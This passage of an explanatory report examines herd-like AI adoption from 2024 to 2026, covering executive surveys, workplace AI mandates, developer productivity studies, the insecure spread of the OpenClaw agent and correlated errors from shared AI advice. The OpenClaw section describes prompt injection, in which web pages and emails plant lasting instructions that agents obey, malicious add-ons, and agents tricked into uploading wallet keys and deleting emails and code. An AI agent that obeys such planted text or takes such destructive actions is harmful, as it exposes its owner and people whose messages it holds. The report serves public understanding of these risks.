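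IBM sells AI and advice on how to use it, so it benefits when executives worry about being late. IBM's vice chairman warned in the survey's foreword that leaders who were not using AI were choosing "not to compete". The question about haste covered technology in general, not AI alone. The same executives gave more cautious answers elsewhere in the survey: 65% said they chose uses for AI by the expected return, and only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

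The behavior they admitted to is also closer to racing than to copying, because an executive who fears falling behind may invest even if she thinks her rivals are only guessing.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey by economists with less commercial interest in AI, reached a similar result. It asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own firms. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Most of these firms had therefore adopted AI in the hope of results they had not yet seen, which is normal for an investment, and their fairly modest expectations hardly suggest a mania.

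Some firms clearly do check whether they have a use for AI before adopting it. When the ONS looked at what had prevented or delayed AI adoption by British firms, one of the most common answers was difficulty finding a use for it, which would not stop a firm that was only following the crowd.

### Orders, rankings and pay

The strongest signs of imitation come from companies that told their staff to use AI whether or not it suited the job. In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that it would be "AI-first". In a memo that Willison (2025) reproduced in part, he wrote that AI use would count in hiring and performance reviews, and that a team could add staff only if it could not automate more of its work. Fortune noted that Uber and Shopify had already made similar announcements. Von Ahn said he would rather accept occasional small losses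 of quality than "move slowly and miss the moment".

Several companies issued such orders in quick succession, but they may not have copied each other, since all of them had just seen the same AI models improve. The rule about performance reviews, however, is hard to explain as a response to evidence. If AI had plainly helped people do their jobs, an ordinary review would have shown it.

Duolingo's employees raised much the same objection. In an April 2026 interview described in *‘I’m not going to force you’* (Munis, 2026), von Ahn said that some of them had asked whether the company just wanted them to use AI for its own sake. He said the company had therefore dropped the rule and would again judge staff on how well they did their work. It had been trying, he said, to "push something that in some cases did not fit". Duolingo had also faced a public backlash, with some longtime users saying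 they were deleting the app, so the staff's objection may not have been the only reason for the change.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, went further and dismissed engineers who did not take up AI tools. At Meta, until shortly before von Ahn's interview, a ranking made by employees listed the company's 250 biggest users of tokens, the small chunks of text in which AI companies measure use. Employees could climb the ranking by using more tokens, even if they produced nothing. Omnisend, a marketing software company, offered raises of 2% to 4% to outstanding AI users, but judged them partly by the time and money they saved, which is a more sensible test.

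Nik Suresh, a consultant to large companies, has collected anecdotes from mostly anonymous sources, several of which Willison (2026) quoted in July. One executive wrote a strategy built entirely around AI for an organisation with more than $2 billion in revenue, then admitted to never having used an AI tool. An engineer at a company that ranked staff by how many AI tokens they used had AI rewrite a codebase in another programming language only to keep his job. Managers at a software supplier privately doubted their customers' claims that AI had made them a hundred times more productive, but kept quiet because contradicting a customer might lose them the contract.

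These are anecdotes, and a consultant with a low opinion of AI strategies probably hears more bad stories than good ones, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. The story about the supplier is still worth taking seriously because it shows how a false impression could last among people who know better. An outsider who saw the customer boasting and the supplier nodding would count two firms that believe in the gains, though it may be that neither does.

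### What programmers produced

Programming is the best place to check whether the enthusiasm is justified, because programmers' tools record who did what and when. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within twelve months. The technology chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

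Comparing users of AI with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters had been far more productive even before they adopted it. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with his or her own earlier record, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to allow for general trends. They found that:

- output hardly moved when the order went out;
- it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI;
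- it went on rising as the developer gained experience, to about one and a half times the earlier level;
- the company as a whole came close to double only in the tenth month.

The share of pull requests that the company later reversed did not increase. The added pull requests were larger than before and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The company therefore got roughly the result it wanted from ordering its staff to use AI, though it may have had little evidence that the order would work.

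The gains came with less scrutiny. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. A flat rate of reversals is reassuring about faults that appear quickly, but less so about faults that take years to surface, particularly when fewer people are looking for them. He and colleagues also warned that the company was an unusually favourable setting, with unlimited access to the tools, and that the gains barely appeared in its older code.

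Programmers can write more code without producing more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. Those who had adopted every generation of AI tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180% more batches of changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

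Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains. Code still needs people to review it, combine it and decide to release it, and they estimated that AI's output is a poor substitute for this effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what that means, suppose code (C) and human review (R) start out at 1 and matter equally. The output of that stage is then

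(½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code with no extra review raises output by about 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Firms can see each other's activity more easily than its value. A manager who hears that a rival's programmers are producing nearly three times as much may therefore hurry to catch up, even if the rival is releasing only 30% more software and has no more customers. However, the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

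### Too many to fire

If a company orders everyone to use a tool, someone should still check whether it works. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption*, by the economist Nicholas Tenev, explains why nobody may do so. In his model, a manager wants her staff to vet a new tool before using it, but she can see only who used it and, later, whose work failed. Her only threat is to fire the people whose work failed, but the more people she fires at once, the harder they are to replace.

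Suppose the tool raises a worker's output by 30%, but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would reduce that output to zero. Vetting is right 80% of the time, and everyone who vets the tool reaches the same verdict.

1. If workers use the tool unchecked, their average output is 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17 times the old level, and there is a 10% chance of total failure.
2. If they vet it and obey the verdict, average output is 1.196, and the chance of failure drops to 2%. Vetting is therefore worth 0.026 per worker.
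3. Suppose ten workers have the tool, and replacing ten people costs half a year's output each. The threat costs the manager 0.02 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.1 on average, because a flawed tool occasionally passes the check. Vetting brings in 0.26, so the threat is worth making, and the workers check.
4. Suppose a thousand workers have it, and replacing so many costs two years' output each. The threat now costs 40 on average and vetting brings in only 26. The manager gives up the threat, nobody checks, and the chance of total failure goes back to 10%.

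So the more widely useful a tool is, the less likely anyone is to vet it. This can happen even if no worker treats the others' use of the tool as evidence that it works. Each is safe because a flaw would hurt the others equally, much as Keynes's investor keeps his reputation when he fails conventionally. In Tenev's model, workers earn extra for using the tool before the results come in, so even a worker who discovers the flaw may keep using it.

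Tenev's main historical example is the formula banks used to price bundles of mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. It could understate the risk that many borrowers would default at once. Interviews with people in the industry showed widespread dissatisfaction with such formulas as early as 2006, but traders kept using them. Their bonuses depended on the profits the formula predicted, and those who preferred another method had trouble persuading their own risk controllers to accept it. Using the standard formula also made traders harder to fire, because a bank could dismiss one reckless trader but hardly a whole trading floor.

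The comparison with AI is more speculative, as Tenev says himself. His example is a legal brief in which a chatbot had invented the court decisions it cited. This example fits his model poorly because the court could easily identify the lawyers responsible and fined them. The silent approvals that He and colleagues found fit better, but overworked reviewers may approve things without comment simply because they have no time. There is no direct evidence yet that workers skip checks on AI because they expect safety in numbers.

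If they do, the remedies are fairly simple. Pay that depends on results gives workers a reason to care whether the tool works. A firm can also announce the order in which it will fire people, for example by seniority. The most senior worker in any group that skips the check then knows she will be fired first, so she checks. The next in line would then be first, so she checks too, and so on down the list. Ranking workers by token use does the opposite, because it rewards them for using the tool whether or not it works.

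### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to describe AI adoption as a rush. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that AI will transform the economy as electricity did, over decades. New methods may appear quickly, but somebody has to turn them into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine.

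Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes matter most. A hospital or bank has to consider regulators, liability and its reputation, so it tends to keep to simple, well-understood systems. Firms also have a reason to keep AI under control without being forced to, because a tool that fails loses them money. They replied to the claim that generative AI had spread faster than any earlier technology by pointing out that it counted people who had only tried it. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, but it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

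One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, sold by the medical-records company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tried it on a hospital's patients. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor used the example to show why medicine has to be careful with complex models. But hundreds of hospitals had installed the tool before the outside test, so it also shows that AI can spread in high-stakes uses before anyone independent has checked it.

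Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on Census data, 57% of American firms using AI used it in three or fewer business areas. In Britain, the share of firms using AI nearly tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, but only 10% of the firms using it said they did so extensively. Large effects on jobs have not shown up either. In the Census survey for winter 2025 to 2026, as summarized by Tabarrok, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed how many people they employed.

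Shallow use and slow adoption do not rule out imitation, though. A firm that bought AI mainly to look modern would also use it in one or two departments for an hour a week, and people can copy one another slowly.

The evidence that safety concerns slow adoption is more mixed. In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the 24.6% of all firms. In May the share in finance and insurance was 33.9%, compared with about 14% in retail. If caution about consequential uses were the main thing slowing adoption, shops should use AI more than banks and clinics do. However, the figures cover AI use in any business function, so a clinic that uses AI to write appointment reminders counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim could therefore be right about diagnosis even if it doesn't apply to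 reminders.

Programming fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument least well. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI's work rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026, less than a year after the order. Review was supposed to limit the pace of this change, but it became less thorough. The GitHub study supports their argument more, since the human stages did hold back what programmers released. Their argument is also mostly about organisations, and individuals can install risky software without asking anyone, as many did with the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026.

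### When copying a rival makes sense

Even a manager who admits to following her competitors may be acting sensibly. They may have used AI longer than she has, and their decision to keep paying for it is evidence that it helps them. That evidence is stronger if she knows they renewed after a year, not just that they signed up.

Firms can also lose out by waiting for proof. Developers in the study by He and colleagues gained about 12% at first and far more after months of practice. A firm that ran a one-month trial would have seen only the smaller gain and might have given up. A rival that starts a year earlier will have staff with a year's more practice, which the late firm cannot buy. Joshua Gans argued that some harms come to light only through use, and the same is true of some benefits.

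Low success rates also do not prove that firms are adopting AI uncritically. Suppose one AI project in four pays off, as in IBM's survey, and the other three return nothing, which is worse than the executives reported. The firm still breaks even if each success returns four times the cost of a project, provided it can stop the failures promptly.

But a rival's good results may not transfer. The gains in that study were concentrated in newer code, so a bank with thirty-year-old software could copy a young company's tools and see almost no benefit. Rivals also advertise successes more readily than failures. Even when adoption is sensible for one firm, it can be bad for everyone if each adoption adds slightly to a risk that all firms share.

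When a firm is wrong to copy others, the harm depends on what it gave up. Duolingo could drop its rule on performance reviews within a year because it had changed little except how managers graded people. A firm that stops training people to review code because its competitors have handed the job to AI will find it much harder to go back.

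## OpenClaw: the rapid spread of an insecure AI agent in early 2026

In early 2026, a great many people installed OpenClaw at home. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that can read its user's files and messages and act through the user's accounts. A person could install it in an evening, without the managers, lawyers and security team who can delay a new tool at a company. Researchers soon found serious weaknesses in it, but people kept installing it.

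In November 2025, Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the software that became OpenClaw. By January it was called Clawdbot. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a trademark complaint, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, explains that OpenClaw is not itself an AI model. The user chooses a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw gives it a memory, connections to other software and instructions for splitting a goal into smaller tasks. It runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through a chat app such as WhatsApp. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, point out that an agent that misreads a request can permanently delete work, not just give a poor answer as a chatbot would.

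An agent like this also reads emails and web pages that strangers wrote. The model can follow instructions hidden in them as if they came from its owner, using all the access its owner has given it.

### Ten days of bad news

Security companies produced many of the early findings, and they sell protection against the dangers they describe. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that does research for the US government, has less to gain. It investigated four incidents:

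- On 25 January a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could reach, with access to the passwords for connected services.
- On 26 January researchers demonstrated that an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace could take over a user's system.
- On 1 February a researcher reported a flaw that let an attacker seize a computer if its owner clicked one link.
- On 3 February researchers showed that a web page could secretly give an agent lasting new instructions.

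MITRE classed most of the techniques involved as demonstrated by researchers, and only a few as already in use by attackers.

The project fixed the flaw involving the link shortly before the flaw became public, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. But owners had to install the fix themselves, and most had not done so by late March, according to a VentureBeat article reposted by Claw Times.

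Criminals were already using the marketplace. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes an audit of 2,857 add-ons that found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. A second security firm had counted at least 1,184 malicious add-ons by 5 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that all 1,184 came from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also traced most of its 703 examples to a few large campaigns. Anyone with a week-old account could publish an add-on, so the marketplace had no way to identify the twelve accounts in advance. Fadilpašić (2026) was still reporting new cases in late June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

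In the same ten days, a linked website called Moltbook leaked its users' data. Matt Schlicht had launched it on 28 January as a social network where AI agents, mostly running on OpenClaw, would post and humans would only watch. He said an AI assistant had built the site and he had not written a line of its code. Within a week, researchers found that outsiders could read and change its database, which held 1.5 million agents' access keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of being told. The leak also revealed that only 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, about 88 each, so the crowd that had amazed visitors represented far fewer people than it appeared to.

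### Hundreds of exposed machines, or half a million

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw installations rose from hundreds to half a million in two months, partly because they measured different things. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported scans by Censys and SecurityScorecard, two companies that search the internet for such machines. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gave a later SecurityScorecard figure. Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* counted every machine with OpenClaw's usual port, a numbered channel for connections, open. The largest figure came from a live search a security executive ran during an interview with VentureBeat.

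| Date in 2026 | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds | Control panels one researcher found | MITRE |
| 31 January | 21,000 | Exposed installations in a Censys scan | eSecurity Planet |
| By 12 February | 40,000 | Agents at 28,663 internet addresses | Techzine |
| 12 February | 135,000 | Installations facing the internet | Constantinescu |
| 18 February | 312,000 | Machines with the usual port open | Flare |
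| Late March | 500,000 | Results of a live Censys search | Claw Times |

OpenClaw was certainly spreading, but some jumps in the count are too sudden to be explained by new users. The figure of 135,000 was far above counts reported earlier the same day, so the scan had probably found more of the machines that were already there. The last figure, half a million worldwide, had supposedly doubled in a week. In mid-March SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. Their total of about 134,000 is hard to reconcile with half a million worldwide a week or so later, unless the two searches were counting different things.

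The number of machines that an attacker could take over directly is more informative. Techzine put it at 12,812 in February, and *ASTELD* (2026) cites just over 15,000 for late March. This number rose by less than 20%, while the reported total grew about twelvefold. Either many owners had updated their software, or the later searches picked up many machines that were never in much danger.

None of these counts can show what share of users were careless, because a scan finds only machines reachable from the internet and misses everyone who set up OpenClaw safely.

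### What the stars meant

The best-known measure of OpenClaw's success was its stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It gained more than 85,000 in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), and the security company AISLE put the total at 200,000 in mid-February. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that it had passed 360,000 by May, making it the sixth most-starred project on the site. Ma and colleagues found that it had added only about 10,000 more by August.

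Starring a project bookmarks it with one click, and people can do it without installing the software. Some may have starred OpenClaw to follow its problems. Few people remove their stars, so someone who starred and installed OpenClaw in January, then deleted it in February, is probably still counted. The total can show that interest grew quickly, but it would barely fall if many users left.

Stars are public, though, so they can attract more people regardless of what they measure. Briefly's *DIY AI bot farm OpenClaw is a security 'dumpster fire'* dates the explosion in popularity to when Simon Willison and Andrej Karpathy, two developers with large followings, took notice. Criminals in the marketplace inflated their add-ons' download counts and ratings to place them above honest ones, evidently expecting newcomers to choose whatever looked popular.

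An information cascade does not explain the whole rush, however, because credible bad news should have stopped a cascade. Karpathy admired Moltbook in late January, but within days he called it a "dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their own computers. The star count kept climbing for months after his warning.

A simpler explanation is that many people wanted what OpenClaw did. Ma and colleagues used an AI model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using it between late January and late April. The most common concern was autonomy, and about 85% of the posts about autonomy described users getting what they wanted. One user was arranging to give the agent a phone number and a debit card. These posts overrepresent people who liked OpenClaw enough to keep writing about it. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation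 Framework* (2026) found that people were more willing to use it if they thought it was better than the alternatives, and less willing if they worried about privacy or risk. These are sensible considerations, but the study's findings do not cover the influence of other people's choices.

### The lobster craze in China

The signs of a herd were stronger in China, where people called using OpenClaw "raising a lobster", after its logo. One Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install the program. Local governments offered grants to businesses that built on it. Engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install it at a customer's home or office.

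One user quoted in Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) worried about affording the running costs but also about being left out. This is closer to a race than to a cascade, since the user did not assume that everyone else knew the tool was good. The Shanghai-based City News Service concluded that anxiety had driven adoption more than practical need, but it cited no survey evidence.

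The same month, Cao and Jiang reported in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that people who had paid for installation were now paying for removal. This loss of enthusiasm is consistent with a cascade, which would end once people learned how little the early adopters had known. Running costs could also explain it, since heavy use of the best models could cost tens of thousands of yuan a month.

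Companies had their own reasons to adopt OpenClaw quickly. According to flyingpenguin's critical blog post *OpenClaw Threat*, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, told an audience that every company needed "an OpenClaw strategy". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it. Microsoft may have concluded that it could make OpenClaw safe, or it may have feared missing the market.

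### Who could have checked

People who installed OpenClaw could have known it was risky, because its own developers warned them. One maintainer said it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line, and Cruz noted in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that even its creator said it was not safe for everyone. Of the four claims in the herd image, the one about warnings is the easiest to confirm, because these warnings were specific and came from people who had good reason to want more users.

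Some institutions and users took precautions. In March the Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies not to install OpenClaw on work computers, and restricted its use at banks. Gordon thought security worries had held back its popularity in the West. Some users ran it on a rented server that held none of their files. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected 543 pieces of safety advice that Reddit users had given one another, including limiting what the agent can reach and requiring a person to approve its actions. But of more than 25,000 posts, they found only 162 that raised a concrete security concern.

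How uncritical the rest were depends on what they could have checked. A programmer who put an agent on the open internet could have tested in minutes whether strangers could reach it, but a retiree in the queue at Tencent could not, and had some reason to trust the engineer at the keyboard. It is also unclear how much of the exposure users caused. *ASTELD* attributes it to setup mistakes, cloud hosting and deliberate choice, while Constantinescu blames default settings that put convenience first. If the defaults were at fault, it was mainly the developers who failed to take a reasonable precaution.

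### What people could undo

Some of the damage from OpenClaw is permanent, even though removing it is easy and a careful owner can change every password in an afternoon. According to Gordon, attackers tricked agents into uploading financial information and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, and some agents deleted emails and code. Stolen messages cannot be made private again, and because a user's inbox contains other people's messages, people who had never installed OpenClaw could also be harmed. On a dating site for agents, one profile used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent.

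The frequency of such losses is unknown. Among posts where Ma and colleagues could identify an outcome, only about 2% were mainly about risk, and these usually described the access a user had granted rather than actual harm. This is mildly reassuring, but people often don't know when their passwords have been stolen.

Even so, the spread of OpenClaw does not fit the precipice metaphor, because the losses fell on people one at a time and the first reports came out within days, before most eventual users had installed the software. People who bought leaded petrol had to wait decades for comparable evidence.

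### After the rush

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. The rate fell from more than 12 a day in late February to about 5 a day from March onwards, which fits Steinberger's claim that the software was getting safer.

In a post on the OpenClaw website, Steinberger wrote that the project had received 1,309 reports by 30 April and closed 746 of them as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports their senders had labelled critical. By this count, most of the reports were invalid, which would have made it hard for an ordinary user to know which to take seriously. However, the project was judging complaints about itself. Steinberger also objected to a widely reported study in which twenty researchers had attacked OpenClaw agents with the safeguards turned off. He said he had designed the software for one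 trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shared an agent with strangers also shared its powers.

In September the security firm Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw as part of an OpenAI programme. It confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical, and the project fixed all those it could act on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The code had improved, but version 2.0, released three weeks earlier, had made OpenClaw easier to install while leaving its sandbox off by default. The sandbox keeps untrusted code away from the rest of the computer. Akhond and colleagues argue that the weaknesses are more than separate bugs, because they keep appearing where the model, its memory and its tools meet. If so, fixing them one by one will not be enough to make OpenClaw secure.

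By then large companies were offering the same kind of agent to a much wider public. OpenAI, which had hired Steinberger in February, launched its Dots agents in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure doesn't measure regular use, but it is about twenty times the highest estimate of exposed OpenClaw installations.

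The bad news about OpenClaw did not put people off personal agents. It is less clear whether the companies learned from it. Steinberger runs a team at OpenAI, so that company at least had access to the experience. A company that runs its own service should be able to fix a flaw for everyone at once, which OpenClaw's developers could not do. But an agent that reads strangers' messages and can spend its owner's money still has OpenClaw's basic problem. If millions of people rely on one company's agent, a single mistake could affect all of them on the same day.

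## Shared AI advice as a new source of herding, 2024 to 2026

An AI that only gives advice can also lead millions of people into the same mistake on the same day, if they all ask it the same question. The AI then causes a rush into something other than AI, such as a bad investment or belief in a false news story.

### A hundred advisers with one source

Suppose 100 financial advisers each judge whether an investment is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, around 10 advisers will be wrong about any one investment. The chance that more than 20 are wrong is less than one in a thousand, and the chance that more than half are wrong is less than one in a trillion trillion.

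Now suppose all 100 advisers ask the same AI model, which is also wrong 10% of the time, and pass on its answer. They will all be wrong about the same one investment in ten and right about the rest.

When advisers share a model, a client with one adviser is no worse off, because the chance of bad advice is still 10%. But a second opinion from another adviser who uses the model is worthless. Both will be wrong 10% of the time, whereas two independent advisers would both be wrong only 1% of the time. The economy may also be worse off, if it can absorb ten bad recommendations but not a hundred. Even if only 60 of the 100 advisers use the model, a majority will still be wrong at the same time in about 10% of cases.

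Human advisers are not fully independent either, since they studied similar textbooks and read the same newspapers. A shared model may also make fewer mistakes than the people who consult it. If it were wrong only 1% of the time, clients would get far less bad advice overall, but on rare occasions they would all get it at once. That trade-off is good if the losses are small and recoverable, but it may be terrible if the shared mistake leads to a disaster from which people can't recover.

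Advisers who rely on the same model can give the same advice without knowing what the others recommend. They share an outside cause, like the Gadarene swine, so they are not herding in the strict sense. Hiding their choices from one another would therefore not help, but using several models would if the models made different mistakes. Herding begins when outsiders see 100 advisers agree and mistake this for 100 independent opinions.

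Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reached a similar result for AI agents that act on their own. If all the agents in a financial system run on the same model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a fault in that model. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that the only remedy is to limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their conclusion about monitoring assumes that nobody can catch an irreversible action in time, which would not be true of a bank that held every large AI trade for an hour so that a person could review it.

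This kind of dependence can build up without anyone choosing it. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, January 2024) describes how this might happen when governments and companies take their hardest questions to AI. On a question such as national housing policy, nobody can easily tell a bad answer from a good one, so mistakes go unnoticed and trust grows. Organisations then take reassurance from seeing others use AI, and their decisions become more alike. Pilditch argues for this process but does not measure it. Two of its steps can be tested: whether people check what AI tells them, and whether they can tell when it is wrong.

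### Accepting wrong answers

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the largest survey on the first question. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, so distrust does not seem to make people check its output.

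It is hard to tell from the 66% figure how much was at stake. People have reason to check a suggested figure for a company's accounts, but not a suggested subject line for an email. They may also misremember how carefully they work.

Experiments don't rely on people's memories, and researchers can control when the AI is wrong. The most thorough is *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton business school. They gave people logic and reasoning problems with ChatGPT in a window beside them, and told them that using it was optional. The researchers made its answers wrong on about half of the problems. People consulted it more than half the time.

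In one experiment, 359 people followed a chatbot's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. The small gap suggests that they noticed few of the errors. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people who adopted the chatbot's answers also became more confident in them. He and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that an incentive to answer correctly raised the share of faulty AI advice people rejected from 20% to 42%. At that rate, if 100 people asked the same faulty AI, about 58 would still give the same wrong answer.

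Cognitive surrender may still have been reasonable for each person, though. According to figures in Brian's Newsletter's *The AI Mind Trick*, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, people gained about 5 points on average. They would have been worse off only if the chatbot had been wrong more than 62% of the time. Shaw and Nave wrote that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. The habit can therefore improve each person's accuracy while making it more likely that many people are wrong at the same time.

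Shaw and Nave used short puzzles in a controlled setting, where nobody lost much by being wrong. Most people probably take more care when choosing a mortgage, but they may also find it harder to spot errors in the advice.

### Giving up a dollar because of a prediction

AI can affect a choice without recommending anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, March 2026) reported four experiments with 1,305 people. Most of the experiments were based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle.

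Each person could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, as the researchers explained, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only Box B.

In the largest experiment, 42% to 45% of people took only Box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when they believed a random device had filled the box. There was no real prediction in either case. Across the first two experiments, the AI label cut earnings by 11% to 43%, depending on whether the box was full or empty.

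Some philosophers defend taking only Box B because, if the predictor is good, people who do so usually get $3, while people who take both boxes usually get only $1. With these amounts, the argument works only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. The participants, who knew nothing about the AI's record, guessed on average that it was right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, people who took one box could expect about $1.86 and people who took both about $2.14. So on either view, the average participant who left the dollar behind had no good reason to do so.

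Naito and Shirado also tested everyday situations, such as a job interview. Without a prediction, people made the equivalent of the one-box choice 11% of the time. An AI's prediction raised this to 27%, and a human expert's raised it to 37%. People were evidently responding to authority in general, and AI had somewhat less of it than an expert did. Unlike an expert, however, one AI system can make predictions about millions of people.

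The paper's title goes a little beyond its evidence. Naito and Shirado recorded which option people chose, and inferred from these choices and from people's explanations that they had considered fewer futures. They also did not test whether predictions make people more like one another. But in the last experiment, the effect persisted even after some people repeatedly saw the AI wrongly predict that they would take both boxes. In the group that always received this prediction, 31% still took only Box B, twice the share in the random condition.

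### When some of the crowd is using AI

People who never consult an AI can still follow its advice, because they watch others who do. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, worked out when this happens by adding AI users to the basic cascade model. In the model, financial analysts decide in turn whether to recommend a share. Some of them use the same AI, so they all have the same signal, and the rest each have an independent one. Everyone sees the earlier recommendations, but nobody knows who used the AI.

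Suppose first that the AI is right 60% of the time and each independent analyst's signal is right 70% of the time.

1. The first analyst recommends buying.
2. The second uses the AI, and it advises selling. If the first analyst had used it, he would have said "sell" too. He must therefore have had independent information, which is better than the AI's, so she recommends buying.
3. Had the AI advised buying, she would also have said "buy". Her recommendation adds nothing to what the first analyst knew, and nobody finds out what the AI advised.
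4. An independent analyst who comes next sees two recommendations to buy, and cannot tell whether they reflect two pieces of evidence or one.

AI users lengthen the run of identical recommendations, which leads others to follow. But sensible analysts know that some of the run may be repetition, so they trust it less and rely on their own signals for longer. If undecided analysts toss a coin, a small share of AI users makes a wrong cascade less likely than with no AI, but a share above one half makes it more likely. If undecided analysts follow their own signals instead, any share of AI users makes a wrong cascade more likely.

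Now suppose that the AI is right 90% of the time and that one analyst in ten uses it.

1. The first analyst recommends buying. He may have used the AI, so his recommendation has a 72% chance of being right (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70%).
2. An independent analyst whose signal says "sell" compares that 72% with her own 70% and recommends buying. Every independent analyst after her does the same, so their information never reaches the group.
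3. Sooner or later an AI user arrives. If the AI says "buy", the run continues. If it says "sell", she breaks the run, however long it is. The others realise that only the AI could have made her do so, and they follow it.

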